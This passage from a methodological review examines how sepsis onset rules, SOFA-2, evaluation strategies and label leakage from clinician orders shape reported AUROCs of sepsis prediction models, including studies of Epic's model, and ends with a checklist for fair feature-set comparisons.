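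The earlier steps vary as well. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* has a stricter antibiotic rule, requiring 72 consecutive hours of intravenous treatment. *FedSepsis* uses a fourth definition of onset, the latest time window in which the patient meets both criteria. That would move patient A's onset to about hour 30 and patient B's to about hour 38. Cohen and colleagues report that *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016) tried SOFA windows that began between 3 and 48 hours before suspicion of infection and ended between 3 and 24 hours after it.

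Teams also measure the two-point rise from different starting points. Suppose a patient arrives with a SOFA score of 4, improves to 2 and returns to 4. Cohen and colleagues measured from the initial value, so they would find no rise. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, measured from the lowest value so far, so under their definition the same patient has sepsis.

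The usual rule for identifying infection requires a culture plus antibiotics, but some databases lack culture records. In the eICU database, only 22 of 208 hospitals had electronic microbiology data, so Zhu and colleagues inferred infection there from billing codes and antibiotics. They tested this substitute on MIMIC-IV, which has both microbiology data and billing codes, and 87.4% of the infections it identified also met the usual rule. That is good agreement, but the usual rule would have excluded about one in eight of those infections.

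None of these onset times marks when doctors would want to act. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians written descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that predicted onset exactly six hours ahead would therefore raise its alarm about an hour after the average clinician would have begun treatment. The study used only eight cases, but its result is a reason to treat any onset rule as a convention. Comparing feature sets requires using the same convention for each, even if no one can show that it is the right one.

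### The same features under three onset rules

Cohen and colleagues measured how the choice of onset rule affects results. Under each rule, they trained boosted decision trees, a recurrent neural network and a Cox model (a standard statistical method for predicting the time to an event). Every model used the same 38 raw variables and 75 derived features to estimate, each hour, the risk of sepsis within six hours.

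| AUROC | Organ dysfunction | Suspicion | Earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Cox model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

Cohen and colleagues report that AUROC differed by 0.01 to 0.05 between algorithms under one rule, and by 0 to 0.06 between rules for one algorithm. The boosted trees did best under every rule and the Cox model did worst. But the boosted trees scored lower under the earlier-event rule (0.829) than the Cox model did under the suspicion rule (0.844). If two teams had published those results separately, a reader comparing them would have picked the wrong algorithm. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.818–0.840 and 0.836–0.852), so chance may have contributed to the reversal, but the boosted trees' lead still disappears in this comparison.

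What holds for the algorithms here also holds for anything else a team might change, including the features. The blood markers in Taneja's study added six points, about as much as the neural network and the Cox model gained when Cohen and colleagues switched from the earlier-event rule to the suspicion rule without changing the features.

Sepsis is much easier to predict under the suspicion rule, more because of which patients stay in the data than because of timing. Like many teams, Cohen and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. If a patient's SOFA score rises at hour 2 and the first culture comes at hour 10, the earlier-event rule puts onset at hour 2 and the patient is excluded. The suspicion rule puts onset at hour 10, so the patient stays. The model then has eight hours of records from someone whose organs are already failing,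 which makes the patient easy to rank above the rest.

To check this, the team dropped everyone the earlier-event rule would exclude and retrained the models under the other two rules. The AUROCs under the suspicion rule fell to 0.851, 0.805 and 0.795, and most of the difference between the rules disappeared.

| Gap between the highest and lowest AUROC across the three rules | Each rule with its own exclusions | Same exclusions for all rules |
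|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Neural network | 0.063 | 0.012 |
| Cox model | 0.064 | 0.015 |

For the neural network and the Cox model, roughly four-fifths of the apparent effect of the onset rule came from the patients it included. For the boosted trees, the share was a little under half. The exclusions also changed the gap between algorithms. Under the suspicion rule, the boosted trees led the neural network by 0.013 with the rule's own exclusions and by 0.046 with the strict ones. Comparing two feature sets on the easier group could likewise hide a real difference, because models using either set would easily identify patients who are obviously ill.

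Changing the SOFA window altered the number of patients considerably but hardly changed the AUROCs. Accepting cultures of other body fluids as well as blood lowered all nine AUROCs by 0.013 to 0.037. The experiment covers one hospital, one feature set and one way of filling in missing values, so the effects may differ in size on other data.

Cohen and colleagues say the higher AUROCs show only that the onset time set by the suspicion rule is easier to predict, which is not a reason to adopt the rule. They consider the organ-dysfunction rule the most clinically meaningful for past records, because Sepsis-3 defines sepsis by organ dysfunction.

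### Epic's model under three definitions

American hospitals also use definitions that differ from Sepsis-3 in more than onset time. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to measure the quality of hospital care, is still based on SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model against all three definitions in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

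The model was version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in November 2022. Epic fixes the design, and each hospital system trains the model on its own records. The inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory values, nursing assessments, drugs and procedures. Dutta and colleagues trained it with a Sepsis-3 label on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England. Between March and August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but staff did not see the scores. The evaluation covered 198,494 encounters.

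| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset time | Two SIRS signs with organ dysfunction | First culture or antibiotic | First of culture, antibiotic and organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC ÷ share with sepsis | 13 | 8 | 6 |

The AUROC is highest under SEP-1, although the team trained the model to predict Sepsis-3. The AUPRC is highest under Sepsis-3, largely because more patients have sepsis under that definition. Dividing each AUPRC by the proportion of patients with sepsis ranks the definitions in the same order as the AUROCs. This correction is rough because the ratio can go higher when sepsis is rarer. A reader who saw only the 0.94 and the 0.85, in two separate papers, would probably attribute the difference to better features.

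Part of the explanation may be how much data the model had by onset. The median time from arrival to onset was 5.8 hours under SEP-1, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 under the Adult Sepsis Event. With the alarm threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the median warning times were 4.5, 3.4 and 1.4 hours, respectively.

The mix of patients had a larger effect than the definition. Emergency visits that ended with the patient going home made up 68.1% of encounters, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3. Most of the patient pairs used to calculate the AUROC of 0.89 therefore match a patient with sepsis with someone well enough to go home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.84 under SEP-1, 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under the Adult Sepsis Event.

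AUROCs from separate papers can differ widely even for the same model. Version 1 of Epic's model is a regression formula with fixed coefficients, so it is the same wherever it runs. Yet Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.63 from a study with a label based on SEP-1 and 0.83 from a study that used billing codes. They also cite Currey and Tarabichi, who evaluated both versions under Sepsis-3 in one emergency department and obtained 0.77 for version 1 and 0.90 for version 2. Only the last two results are much use for judging the models themselves, because they share a sepsis definition and a setting.

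Dutta and colleagues then tested whether the model still worked before doctors had begun to act, using a test that Kamran and colleagues had devised for version 1. They kept only the predictions made before a particular order. When this was the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly under SEP-1 and did not fall under the other two definitions. For Sepsis-3, the lack of a fall was almost inevitable, because onset was defined as the first culture or antibiotic and predictions after onset were already excluded, so the cutoff removed few additional predictions.

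Keeping only the predictions made before the first lactate order made a bigger difference. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The most likely reason is that sepsis was more common in the remaining group and the patients were harder to tell apart. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not deteriorate significantly before clinical recognition. That fits the results for cultures and antibiotics, but it is hard to reconcile with the AUROC drop before lactate orders.

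### Which predictions count

Once the patients, the label and the onset time are fixed, a team still has to decide which of a model's predictions to score. The AUROC of 0.89 for Epic's model uses only the highest score in each encounter before onset or discharge. When Dutta and colleagues instead scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.84. With a 24-hour window, the AUPRC was 0.05, compared with 0.24 for whole encounters.

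*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three common evaluation strategies on the same models. A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin trained neural networks on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then tested them on held-out MIMIC-IV patients and on 40,132 stays in Charité's own intensive-care units.

- **Fixed horizon**: the evaluation takes one prediction per patient, a set number of hours before onset.
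- **Peak score**: it takes the highest score that the patient reaches at any time before onset.
- **Continuous**: it takes every hourly prediction before onset. For a patient with sepsis, the hours within the horizon count as positive and earlier hours as negative. For a patient without sepsis, every hour counts as negative.

Patients without sepsis have no onset, so a team must choose where their records end. It can use the whole stay, which the Berlin team cut off at seven days. Or it can use onset matching, pairing each patient without sepsis with one who developed it and ending the record at the same number of hours after admission as the matched patient's onset.

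An invented pair shows why this matters. One patient develops sepsis at hour 12. The other never does, and goes home at hour 60.

| Score that enters the evaluation | Patient with sepsis | Other patient, whole stay | Other patient, record ends at hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon of 6 hours | 0.30 (hour 6) | 0.05 (hour 54) | 0.35 (hour 6) |
| Peak score | 0.60 (hour 10) | 0.65 (hour 41) | 0.40 (hour 9) |

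With a fixed horizon and the whole stay, the model ranks the pair correctly because the patient with sepsis is compared with someone who is nearly ready to leave. With matching, both patients are compared at hour 6, and the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Matching has the opposite effect on the peak score. Over 60 hours, the second patient has many chances of one high score, so the model ranks the pair incorrectly, and matching removes most of those chances.

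The real results on MIMIC-IV followed the same pattern. Matching lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14 and the continuous AUROC by 0.06, and raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.04. Without matching, the continuous AUROC in the Berlin data was 0.67 and the fixed-horizon AUROC was 0.61. Matching hardly changed either there, but raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.08.

The prediction horizon also affects the result. On MIMIC-IV, the continuous AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.87 when the team shortened the horizon from six hours to one without retraining the models.

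The Berlin team prefers continuous evaluation without matching, because hospitals monitor patients from admission to discharge and don't know when onset will come. The PPV from continuous evaluation is also the chance that sepsis will follow a particular alarm within the horizon, which is what staff need to know, whereas a PPV from peak scores is the proportion of flagged patients who develop sepsis. The drawback of continuous evaluation is that the AUROC includes the hours before discharge, when patients without sepsis are easy to recognise, so a team that wants a harder test of its features may reasonably match.

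Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, attribute the limited use of real-time sepsis models in hospitals to inconsistent validation and potential biases. They include external full-window validation, testing a model at another hospital on predictions from the whole stay, in a comprehensive evaluation. Continuous evaluation is closest to this. A fixed-horizon AUROC leaves out nearly all the hours in which a working system could raise false alarms.

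A published ranking of two models or feature sets usually holds across evaluation strategies, but it can change even when the label is the same. The Berlin team also trained logistic regression models on 772 features, most of them summaries of the past 4, 8 and 16 hours. With a six-hour horizon, the neural networks beat these models in every test except the fixed-horizon evaluation without matching on the Berlin data, where logistic regression did better.

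### What SOFA-2 changes

The sepsis label has begun to change, because Sepsis-3 depends on SOFA and the 2025 revision of SOFA alters what counts as a two-point rise. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) combined several rounds of expert voting with data on 3.34 million intensive-care patients in nine countries. The revised score keeps the overall form of the original but changes many of the cut-offs and some of the inputs.

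| Organ system | 2 points in the original SOFA | 2 points in SOFA-2 | Inputs SOFA-2 adds or uses differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio below 300 | Oxygen ratio of 225 or below | Type of breathing support; oxygen saturation when there is no arterial sample |
| Liver | Bilirubin of 2.0–5.9 mg/dL | Bilirubin of about 3–6 mg/dL | None |
| Circulation | A low dose of dopamine, or any dobutamine | Noradrenaline and adrenaline up to 0.2 micrograms per kg a minute together, or any other drug that supports the circulation | Combined dose of noradrenaline and adrenaline; any other such drug |
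| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale of 10–12 | Glasgow Coma Scale of 9–12 | Drugs for delirium, which score 1 point |
| Kidneys | Creatinine of 2.0–3.4 mg/dL | Revised | Urine output per kilogram of body weight; dialysis |

Small changes in cut-offs can add or remove a label. If a patient's oxygen ratio falls from 420 to 280 and nothing else changes, the original score rises by two points, enough for sepsis, but SOFA-2 rises by only one. If a patient with low blood pressure starts a small dose of noradrenaline, the cardiovascular score rises from 1 to 3 in the original but only from 1 to 2 in SOFA-2. Other patients gain a label under SOFA-2, for example when staff measured oxygen saturation but never took an arterial sample.

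Zhu and colleagues computed the original SOFA score and SOFA-2 for 74,615 patients with suspected infection in MIMIC-IV, eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb, and used each score to label the patients by Sepsis-3. The two labels agreed for 89.6% of patients. Another 6.8% met Sepsis-3 only with SOFA-2, and 3.5% only with the original score.

Agreement looks weaker when patients without sepsis under either version are excluded. Of the 41,450 patients with sepsis under at least one version, 19% had it under only one. Among the 33,701 with sepsis under both, the onset fell in the same hour for 61%, came earlier with SOFA-2 for 23% and came earlier with the original score for 16%. Only about half of the 41,450 patients therefore had the same label and hour of onset under both versions. For a model that predicts sepsis a few hours ahead, switching versions changes the training examples from the other half.

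Most of the disagreements between SOFA-2 and the original SOFA came from the lung and kidney scores. Patients labelled with sepsis by only one version died in intensive care more often (9.2% for SOFA-2 only and 8.3% for the original only) than patients with no label (6.7%), so these labels were not simply errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise calculating both scores until experts agree on updated criteria for sepsis.

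SOFA-2 also makes the label more dependent on what a hospital records. Zhu and colleagues found that several of the variables it needs were less complete in eICU than in the other two databases. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, a commentary on the revision, welcomes its written rules for missing values and for patients on long-term dialysis, whom hospitals had scored in different ways. These rules help other teams reproduce a score, but they cannot supply the missing measurements. Only 116,481 of the roughly one million patients in Ranzani and colleagues' analysis of the total score had complete data. The main analysis treated missing values as normal, so a patient could have a low score because an organ worked well or because nobody tested it.

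### Holding the label fixed

A team comparing feature sets can prevent most of these problems before training any models. An ablation, which retrains one model with and without some of its features, needs the same precautions.

1. Write the label as code, run it once and save the result: a file with one line per patient that gives the label and the hour of onset. Every feature set then trains and tests against that file.
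2. Apply the exclusions once, for all feature sets. If the team wants to try several onset rules, it should use the strictest exclusions throughout, as Cohen and colleagues did in their second analysis. A feature with many missing values must not remove patients from one side of the comparison only.
3. Fix the evaluation strategy, the prediction horizon and the point at which the records of patients without sepsis end.
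4. Repeat the whole comparison under at least one other onset rule, and since October 2025 preferably under both versions of SOFA.

In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the boosted trees ranked first, the neural network second and the Cox model last under every onset rule, set of exclusions and choice of cultures. However, the boosted trees' lead over the Cox model ranged from 0.025 to 0.056 in AUROC. A claim that certain features add 0.03 to the AUROC is therefore more credible if it is reported as a range across several labels than as one number.

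Readers can't rerun a comparison between two published papers unless both teams released their code, which is why Cohen and colleagues recommend publishing it with the full procedure for extracting the label. Without the code, readers can still check whether the papers use the same infection rule, SOFA version and baseline, onset rule, early exclusions, horizon and evaluation strategy. The known effects of such differences are up to 0.06 for the onset rule with its exclusions, 0.09 for the choice between SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event, and 0.14 for onset matching with a fixed horizon. A gap of 0.05 between papers that differ in this way is no evidence that either feature set is better.

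## Checking for features that reveal the diagnosis

A comparison between two feature sets can mislead if one of them contains the answer, even when both use the same label, onset rule and patients. A model that uses antibiotic orders will rank patients with sepsis well, because doctors order antibiotics for patients they already think are infected. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that a feature carries information that exists only because clinicians already suspect or treat the condition, or because the feature is part of the label. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2024) describes the usual advice, to use nothing recorded after the moment of prediction, as too simple. A model making a prediction at one o'clock can use an antibiotic order placed at noon without breaking that rule, even though the doctor already suspected infection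 when placing the order.

### Features that are part of the label

When a model uses the SOFA score to predict a Sepsis-3 label at the hour of onset, one of its features contains half of the label, because the label depends on a two-point rise in SOFA. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call this incorporation bias. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism screening models, covers an extreme case, in which the answers to a questionnaire serve as features and the questionnaire's score decides the label, so the model only relearns the scoring rule.

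A prediction horizon of a few hours weakens the overlap but doesn't remove it. A patient might arrive with a SOFA score of 0 and then have their platelet count drop to 130,000, which scores one point. The score now helps predict sepsis partly because falling platelets are a sign of illness, and partly because the patient needs only one more point to meet the label's threshold. The second effect would be much smaller under a label based on billing codes, so the gain from adding SOFA to a feature set under one label is a poor guide to the gain under another.

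Lists of important features cannot separate the two effects. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models in the intensive care* reports the 20 features that mattered most to a boosted-tree model predicting sepsis four hours ahead, including antibiotics, breathing rate, temperature, ventilation and heart rate. The researchers noted that these relate to the definitions of Sepsis-3 or SIRS, and took this as a sign that the model is easy to interpret. But a model that was partly reconstructing its own label would produce the same list. Antibiotics are the most doubtful entry because they are part of the label. Weissman and colleagues also found that clinicians tend to want them well before the Sepsis-3 onset, so the order may often already be in the record four hours before onset.

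### Features that record a clinician's act

Orders for antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures would reveal clinicians' judgment about a patient even if no label depended on them. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) divides hospital data into clinician-initiated data and other data. A non-routine order for a blood test is clinician-initiated because someone decided that this patient needed it. The test result is not, because it depends on the patient's body, and neither is a routine order, because no one chose it for a particular patient.

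To test how well clinicians' decisions predict patient outcomes, researchers trained neural networks on billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed what staff had ordered and done by the end of the first calendar day, along with demographic and admission details, but no vital signs, test results or notes. The AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay. Published models that used the full records of patients at two hospitals had reached 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86. The patients differed, so the comparison is only approximate, and none of the outcomes was sepsis. Still, the models trained on billing records came within about 0.06 of those trained on full records.

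A model that gives weight to test orders can also mislead doctors. Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks unwell, and is reassured when the result is normal. The model may still give the patient a high risk score because the test was ordered, and that score may lead the doctor to look for a problem without any new sign of illness.

### Signals in whether and when staff measure

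Even without a column for orders, a feature set can reveal which tests staff ordered. A lactate value is present only if someone ordered the test, and if it is missing, probably no one thought the test necessary. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) defines informative missingness as a difference in a measurement's distribution between patients whom staff measure and those whom they don't. The timing of a test can predict outcomes better than its result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a study of white cell counts in which patients with abnormal counts were more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts taken at unusual hours.

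Prasad and colleagues give figures on lactate testing in their training data, which covered 574 patients with sepsis and 590 without from the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital.

| First lactate test | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 71% | 30% |
| After 1 to 3 hours | 20% | 13% |
| After 3 hours or more | 8% | 6% |
| Never | 1% | 51% |

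These percentages give an AUROC of about 0.78 for a "model" that ignores every lactate result and ranks patients only by how soon staff sent the test. On the same patients, Prasad's team got 0.78 from a real model with nine features, including age, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The lactate ranking would be useless at triage, before anyone has ordered a test. The label also inflates its AUROC, because the surveillance criteria the team used count a raised lactate as evidence of organ dysfunction, and a patient without a test can't have a raised result.

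The way a team fills in missing values affects how easily an algorithm can pick up this signal. Prasad and colleagues criticise a model by Delahanty and colleagues that reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 in emergency departments. Delahanty's team replaced every missing value with –9,999 and reported that this worked better than the alternatives. No patient has a lactate of –9,999, so a decision tree can separate all the untested patients from the rest and learn how rarely they have sepsis. This probably explains some of the high AUROC, but measuring how much would require retraining the model.

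The harm falls on patients whose illness no one has noticed. Prasad and colleagues describe an "awareness deadlock" in which a doctor who suspects nothing orders no tests, the model predicts a low risk because there are no tests, and the low risk reassures the doctor. They cite a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which had accounted for informative observations.

### Epic's model before the first order

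Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is the best-studied case of suspected leakage. It is a penalised logistic regression that Epic trained on records from three health systems and released in 2018. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, that its 50 variables include medication orders. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model at the University of Michigan, explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* that Epic had labelled a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians recognised sepsis, using inputs that included some of the actions that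 mark that recognition.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. It covered about 38,500 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's documents gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity was 33% and PPV 12%, and the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The Michigan team's different sepsis label probably accounts for part of the drop in AUROC, as Lasko and colleagues also point out. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of onset.

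Healthcare Innovation reports that the study's model flagged 843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, and that 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics. The model missed the other 1,709, of whom 60% had received timely antibiotics. It therefore flagged about 39% of the patients who received timely antibiotics and about 21% of those who did not. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty, since obvious sepsis is easier for both doctors and models to recognize.

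Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for leakage more directly. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) met either the Adult Sepsis Event or the SEP-1 criteria for sepsis. The model had scored each patient every 20 minutes. They took the highest score in each hospitalisation before a cut-off time, then repeated this with progressively earlier cut-offs. A score of 6 or more out of 100 counted as an alert.

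| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or a blood culture | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The figure of 0.87 includes scores from after onset, so it doesn't measure prediction. A PPV of 5% is about the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so an alert before the first order gave staff no useful information. Of the patients with sepsis, 84.8% had at least one such order before they met the criteria. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of hospitalisations with sepsis, antibiotics in 23.7% and blood cultures in 20.0%.

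Kamran and colleagues then repeated the test with one type of order at a time. The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when they kept only scores from before the blood culture order, and least, to 0.61, when they used the order for fluids. The AUROCs for lactate and antibiotics were in between. The AUROC was 0.49 when the cut-off was the first diagnostic order (lactate or a culture) and 0.55 when it was the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). The team attributes these differences to doctors ordering cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, and to diagnostic orders tending to come earlier, when less information is available.

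An earlier cut-off removes data as well as hints of the diagnosis. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To check the effect of having less data, Kamran's team divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the amount of data available. Epic's model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the data increased. The team also built a comparison model, another penalised logistic regression, which used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, and so had no access to the current stay's orders.

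| AUROC | Epic version 1 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fall | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The comparison model's fall of 0.09 can't come from orders, so it gives a rough idea of how much harder the earlier task is. That leaves about 0.06 of the fall in Epic's model that its order features might explain. This is only an estimate, because the models differ in other ways too. The change in ranking matters more to a reader comparing feature sets. Epic's model leads by 0.02 with one cut-off and trails by 0.04 with the other.

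The AUROC of 0.47 needs some caution because it is below the 0.5 expected from random scores, and leakage alone wouldn't push it that low. A more likely cause is the use of peak scores on records of unequal length. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and most had an order before that, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Onset matching, which corrects for this, raised peak-score AUROCs by 0.04 to 0.08 in the Berlin team's tests. A gain of that size would put Epic's model slightly above chance, though it would still be a poor model. The study also covers only one hospital, and the first order is only a proxy for when a doctor first suspects sepsis.

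### The case for dropping such features and the case for keeping them

Kamran and colleagues warn that medications, laboratory tests and treatments can encode clinical suspicion, and that models with these features may perform well on past records without finding any patients whom doctors have missed. On this view, a fair comparison excludes these features. Excluding them lowers accuracy. Prasad's nine-feature model, which used only what staff record for nearly everyone at triage, had an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients and 0.74 to 0.79 at four hospitals. The team recovered some of the lost accuracy without any tests by adding a marker for serious chronic illness and three yes/no questions for staff to answer after the triage interview, which raised the held-out AUROC to 0.83. The extra questions take staff time, which accumulates across patients in a crowded emergency department.

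The argument for keeping these features is that they carry real information and are available in time. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and they see no reason to deny a model information that an expert would ask for. They expect that removing every pattern that depends on local practice could greatly reduce accuracy. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a review, adds that surgery and trauma cause inflammation that looks like sepsis, and that cultures or the start of antibiotics help to distinguish an infection from it. But a model that uses these features depends on local habits. If it relies on lactate orders, it will do worse in a hospital where triage nurses send a lactate for everyone, because the order there doesn't distinguish one patient from another.

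Epic has defended version 1 mainly by citing its results in use. In 2021 a representative told Fierce Healthcare that the Michigan analysis had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment and used a low alert threshold, and that customers can see the full formula and inputs. After Kamran's paper, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without more antibiotic use. A randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, supports part of this defence. Emergency patients whose doctors could see the warning received antibiotics faster and had more days alive and out of hospital.

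These results don't contradict Kamran's, because the two studies tested different things. Kamran measured whether the model could rank patients before doctors acted. MetroHealth tested an alert together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who responded to it. An alert that comes after a lactate order but before antibiotics gives the doctor no new information about who might be ill, but it could still speed up treatment. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which Epic's model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

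The alert's purpose therefore settles most of the disagreement. If it is meant to find patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, order and treatment features are useless when the alert needs to fire, so the comparison should use only physiological features and score predictions only up to the first order. If it is meant to rank patients already under investigation, the order and treatment features can stay, but both models must have the same orders at the same times, and each must outperform a model trained on the orders alone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose using their billing-record results as this kind of baseline. Comparing a model that has order features with one that lacks them, scored up to onset, is unfair for either purpose.

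Version 2 of Epic's model shows that the presence of such features isn't conclusive either. Epic made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, but version 2 still uses drugs and procedures as inputs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using a Sepsis-3 label, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

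| AUROC of version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Sepsis-3 onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

A fall of 0.01 to 0.03 is much smaller than version 1's fall of 0.15 at Michigan, and smaller than the fall before lactate orders that Dutta and colleagues found for version 2. Some of the difference from version 1 may come from the new label and patients, because version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before onset on these same encounters. Wong and colleagues add that staff were already receiving version 2's alerts. Those alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that made patients count as septic, which would inflate the AUROC. The study also left out the 10–30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count,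 because version 2 has no reliable score for them. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

### Tagging the features and testing each group

A team can find out how much of its own result depends on such features with some bookkeeping and a few extra training runs.

1. Fix the moment of prediction and check that each value was in the record by then. The time that counts is when the system stored the value, because staff often enter things late. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical* *Outcomes*, show how often teams get this wrong. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome of the current stay from MIMIC data, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's diagnostic codes, which the hospital finalises only after discharge. Models that Ramadan's team trained on those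 codes alone predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.97, and "brain death" was among the strongest features. The team advises publishing a short statement of when each class of variable becomes available.

2. Tag each feature as physiology, order or treatment, and mark separately whether it is a component of the label. A feature often needs both kinds of tag.

| Feature | Tag | Label component under Sepsis-3 |
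|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Physiology | No |
| Creatinine value | Physiology | Yes, through the kidney score |
| Lactate value | Physiology | No |
| Whether staff sent a lactate, or hours since the last one | Order | No |
| Blood culture order | Order | Yes, as evidence of suspected infection |
| Antibiotic | Treatment | Yes, as evidence of suspected infection |
| Noradrenaline dose | Treatment | Yes, through the circulation score |
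| Total SOFA score | Physiology and treatment | Yes |

The last column depends on which sepsis label a study uses. Temperature is part of the label under a SIRS-based rule, and lactate is part of it under the Adult Sepsis Event. For tests, it helps to count how many patients with and without sepsis have any value. With a split like Prasad's 99% against 49%, a model can learn from whether the test was ordered as well as from its result.

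3. Train the model on all the features, then without each group, and once on the orders and treatments alone. Removing the order group takes more than deleting the order columns. If the team keeps lactate and fills the gaps with the average, every untested patient has exactly the same value, and a tree can find it almost as easily as –9,999. The surest remedy is to drop tests that staff order selectively and keep measurements that nearly everyone has.

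4. Score every version twice, up to onset and up to the first order, on the same patients. The records of patients without sepsis should end at a comparable hour, otherwise the result will repeat the problem with the 0.47. Lasko and colleagues describe a related leak: if the records of patients without sepsis run to discharge, time since admission and events such as coming off a ventilator reveal who never fell ill.

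Under Sepsis-3, the label components include every measurement behind the SOFA score, so removing them takes away much of what doctors know about a failing organ. The AUROC without them is therefore a lower limit. If two feature sets keep their ranking with and without the label components, the ranking probably doesn't depend on overlap with the label.

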